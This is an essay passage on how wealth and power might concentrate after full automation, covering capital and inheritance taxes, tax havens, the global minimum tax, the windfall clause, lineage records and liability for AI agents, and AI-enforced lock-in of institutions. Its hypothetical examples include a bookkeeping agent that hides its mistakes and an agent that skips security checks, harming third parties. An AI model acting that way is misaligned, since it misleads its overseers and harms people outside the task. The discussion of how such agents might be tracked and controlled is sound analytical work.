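In the earlier example, the thrifty owner's fortune earns a 30% return and grows by 29.7% a year, while everyone else's grows by 27%. If the government takes 2.7% of the thrifty owner's wealth each year and spends it on pensions, both fortunes grow at 27% and their shares of total wealth stop changing.

A smaller tax can limit concentration if the government gives the money to the other owners and they invest it. With a gap in growth of s and a yearly tax of τ, the thrifty owner's share changes at the rate

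dw/dt = w[s(1 − w) − τ]

As long as the tax is smaller than the gap, the share settles at 1 − τ/s.

| Yearly tax on the thrifty owner's wealth | Eventual share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 81% |
| 1.35% | 50% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 2.7% | 0% |

The same ratio appears in a model with no economic growth. In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), people repeatedly trade in pairs, and the richer of the two has slightly better odds of gaining. The richest person's eventual share depends only on the ratio of the tax rate to this advantage. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) notes that the concentrated share drops to zero once redistribution matches the advantage. These results don't account for changes in how much people save when they are taxed.

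Economists usually prefer taxes that change people's decisions as little as possible. Trammell points out that if capital does all the work and its return is constant, a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, doesn't distort any decisions. Suppose the tax is 25%, so goods priced at $100 cost $125. An owner who instead invests the $125 for a year at 30% has $162.50, which buys goods priced at $130 before tax. Without the tax, investing $100 would buy the same goods a year later, so the tax doesn't change the reward for saving.

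For the same reason, the tax doesn't stop capital from concentrating. Patient owners still save more, so their share of it grows. The others can live on their yearly payments, as the impatient households in Becker's model lived on their wages, and end up owning no capital. They might live very well. Trammell wants to spread ownership as well as income, because he thinks power comes with ownership. This requires a tax that takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes.

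Trammell thinks inheritances are especially suitable to tax. People seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing large inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. The government could use the money to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

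An inheritance tax works slowly, however. A 40% tax every 30 years reduces a fortune's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year. Cancelling a gap of 2.7 points a year would require a rate of about 56%, or 99.97% if owners lived for 300 years.

A minimum spending rule, like the one for American foundations, would narrow the gap more directly. At a 30% return, the thrifty owner spends 0.3% of their wealth each year and the others spend 3%. If everyone had to spend at least 3%, all fortunes would grow at 27%. Trammell calls such a rule a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level, but thinks it might be easier to defend politically because nobody has to call it a tax. Owners would have a reason to pass off investments, such as research, as spending. Trammell thinks a maximum spending rate might also be needed, to stop poorer people from using up assets that they and their heirs could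 never replace.

### Who would pay for a capital tax

Albrecht objects that the assumptions behind Trammell's forecast undermine the case for taxing capital. If owners can accumulate capital quickly and move it anywhere, they can also avoid a tax on it. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half of all income from capital. Investors will then build fewer machines, until the return before tax rises to 10%. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. Owners could not avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

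This is a good argument against heavy capital taxes while people still earn wages, but it is weaker after full automation. If the return stays at 30% however many machines there are, building fewer machines doesn't raise the return, so owners can't pass the tax on. There are also few wages left for the tax to reduce.

The drawback is then slower growth. Trammell acknowledges that this drawback would be worse than it is today, because better technology now drives long-run growth, while in a fully automated economy the growth rate depends on how much people save. After 50 years, an economy that grows at 27% a year is less than half the size of one that grows at 29.7%. Someone who mainly cares about the incomes of the poor might prefer the faster growth if the poor receive some of it.

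Albrecht also disputes that a capital tax is the only remedy, since governments could tax consumption or land. Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, which is a small part of the world's income. A consumption tax could raise much more. So Albrecht is right if the aim is to equalise what people can spend, but equalising what they own would still require a capital tax, as Trammell argues.

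### When countries compete for capital

One country acting alone would lose capital to others. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the income. If one country raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5%, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At a return of 100%, this would take about seven months.

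Trammell gives other reasons to expect capital to become more mobile. Factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. Equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete faster than it used to, so owners replace it sooner and can choose a new location when they do.

Tax havens have stayed small partly because their populations are small, so larger countries can put pressure on them. Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy after the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American clients. After full automation, a haven could grow until nobody could threaten it. A haven might start with 1% of the world's capital and attract a fifth of all new investment from everywhere else. If owners reinvested all their returns, it would have half of the world's capital after about 70 years at a return of 5%, but in less than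 15 years at 30%.

Selection would then act on countries as well as fortunes. Countries that did not redistribute wealth would gain a larger share of the world economy, and a government that did so successfully could end up governing a tiny part of it. Davidson's analysis of trade suggests that a bloc with more than half of world output could cut off trade with such a haven and still outgrow it. But the bloc would have to act before it lost that majority, and its members would have to resist the temptation to become havens themselves.

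The closest thing to such a bloc is the group of countries that agreed in 2021 to a global minimum tax, under which large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they book them. More than 65 countries have begun to implement it, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). When a tax haven charges less, other countries can collect the difference, so the haven gains little by undercutting them.

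In January 2026, however, the participating countries exempted corporate groups with an American parent company from most of the rules. These groups must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made there (EY, 2026). Milin and Georges consider the compromise better than abandoning the tax (*The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*). Still, the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, was powerful enough to obtain an exemption.

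Even a perfectly enforced minimum tax of 15% would do little to stop concentration. It would reduce everybody's return from 30% to 25.5%, and the thrifty owner's growth advantage from 2.7 to 2.3 percentage points. A tax that stopped divergence would have to be much higher on the largest fortunes, and countries have never agreed on such a tax.

In November 2026, California voters also rejected a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth. Opponents argued that it would drive the rich out of the state (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Voters passed a separate measure that makes such taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California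 billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

The spending shows how much wealthy people will pay to protect their position, though it doesn't prove that money decided the vote. The tax would have had little effect on long-run selection, because an owner whose wealth grows 2.7 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's makes up for a one-time 5% loss in about two years.

### Changing who starts with what

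Antitrust law can break up a firm without reducing its owners' wealth. After the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the successor companies and became richer as their share prices rose. Courts can also reduce a firm's lead without breaking it up. In 2025, the judge who let Google keep Chrome ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. A similar order for AI developers would help rivals catch up, and in RAND's model, rivals' ability to catch up matters more than the size of the original lead.

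Governments could instead spread ownership before the largest gains arrive. Trammell suggests helping small investors pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. He also mentions a 2025 proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities.

Some governments already give people shares. Under an American law of July 2025, each child born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000, invested in a fund of American shares. With about 3.6 million births a year, this is roughly 0.002% of American household wealth each year. The children can eventually spend the money, so the effect may not last. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many people sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group owned much of the country's industry.

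A public fund avoids this problem because citizens can't sell their part of it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Like a foundation, such a fund loses share if it spends faster than other owners. In the example with a 30% return, it can spend up to 3% of its value each year without losing share, which is also Norway's current guideline. A government that drew heavily on the fund in every recession would lose share, just as an impatient heir would.

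Under the *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose the developer owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a developer that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would owe about $370 billion. Anthropic's profits are far too small to trigger the clause.

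Such a promise costs little while huge profits seem unlikely, so developers might agree to it early, but they may not keep it. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything more for its nonprofit parent. The cap made raising money harder, and OpenAI dropped it in its 2025 restructuring, before any investor had reached it. The nonprofit instead received about 26% of the company, which may turn out to be worth a great deal. Developers without a windfall clause can offer investors more, so selection also works against those that adopt one voluntarily. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this, at least within one country.

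### Who may copy an agent

People can steer the evolution of AI agents only if they know which agents descend from which others. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering each version's instructions, memories, tools and training changes. Each version would also carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. If a bookkeeping agent turned out to hide its mistakes, the developer could trace every version that inherited the fault, and cloud companies could refuse to run them.

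Revoking a signature wouldn't work for a stolen or open-weight model on someone's own hardware, which may ignore the revocation. The system might still keep the number of such agents small, because a large population needs many chips, and data centres are easier to inspect than software. Records also need constant updating. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory while running, so a developer who only recorded official releases would miss most of the changes.

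Liability can reduce the growth of harmful agents without anyone having to inspect them. Suppose an agent saves its operator $5 a day by skipping security checks, but causes others a $10,000 loss once every 1,000 days, an average of $10 a day. If victims obtain full compensation in more than half of the cases, the shortcut costs the operator more than it saves. If victims rarely discover who caused the loss, selection still favours the shortcut.

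Recent laws make compensation somewhat easier to get. Since January 2026, companies that develop or use AI can't defend themselves in California courts by arguing that the AI acted on its own. European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make producers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. But those rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data rather than purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help someone whose agent gave bad pension advice.

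Liability also requires a defendant who can pay. An agent with no owner could cause a loss far larger than its savings and go bankrupt. One solution would be to let agents rent computing only if they have a registered owner or enough insurance. Another is to stop agents from owning anything, which is also the first of Korinek's conditions for humans to keep their income. Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would forbid AI systems to own property or manage companies.

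Such bans may be easy to evade. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already allows software to control a company with no human members. A person could also be the legal owner while an agent made every decision. And a country that let agents own themselves might attract them, just as a low-tax country attracts capital.

### A single authority

Tax havens and havens for agents exist because no one can make rules for the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, for example by treating its followers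 better.

A singleton could end selection or choose its direction. It could tax every large fortune, decide which agents may be copied and prevent a race to colonize space. It wouldn't have to run people's lives, and might allow many different societies to compete within limits. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

The main danger is that a bad singleton would have no rivals. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. Selection among countries is harsh, but it corrects some mistakes. Under a singleton, a mistake might last as long as the singleton does.

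Countries might solve the most urgent problems with something narrower, such as a treaty that covers only capital taxes and self-copying agents and leaves them free to differ in everything else. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all of their military and police AI. Each side would need to inspect the other's systems closely enough to know that they would obey it, but nobody yet understands AI systems well enough for such an inspection to be convincing.

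### How long such an order could last

Past rulers have died, and their successors have wanted different things, which limited how long any ruler's goals were pursued. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, would remove this limit. They concluded that institutions run by such AI could probably pursue almost any set of values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

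In MacAskill's account of how this could work, the rulers write a constitution and train an AI to enforce it. They give this AI control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever its successors have to interpret the constitution, they can reload the original AI and ask it, as if the American Supreme Court could consult James Madison.

Comparing copies makes accidental change extremely unlikely. Suppose an AI keeps eleven copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies every year to match the majority. The original is lost only if at least six copies are damaged in the same year. The chance of this happening even once in a trillion years is about 1 in 2,000. By contrast, almost all the AI lineages that lost their values at the same rate but never checked them had changed after 10,000 generations.

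The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A rebel with access to all of them, or a flaw in the original, could defeat the arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people can make AI reliably pursue the values they choose, and that the institution can defend itself, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers support it. They claim only that this would be technically possible, so their argument is a reason for caution rather than a forecast.

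A temporary government could become permanent without anyone planning it. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. Selection could also end without any world government, if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could take anything from anyone else. Whoever claimed the most star systems first could then keep them indefinitely.

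Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build general AI became so powerful that it governed the world in practice. It tentatively recommends that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single company or country, lead the project. Each member would have a fixed number of votes. If votes depended on population and digital citizens could vote, selection would favor the countries that multiplied them fastest. A country with a million digital citizens, doubling every month, would have more of them than the world's eight billion people in about 13 months. But fixed votes would match the population less closely over time.

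The note also recommends that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years, as did that of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States had a majority of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreement and accepted a smaller share under the permanent one in 1973. Giving up control of the world would be much harder than giving up control of a satellite network, and nobody else could force a coalition with an overwhelming lead in AI to keep its promise.
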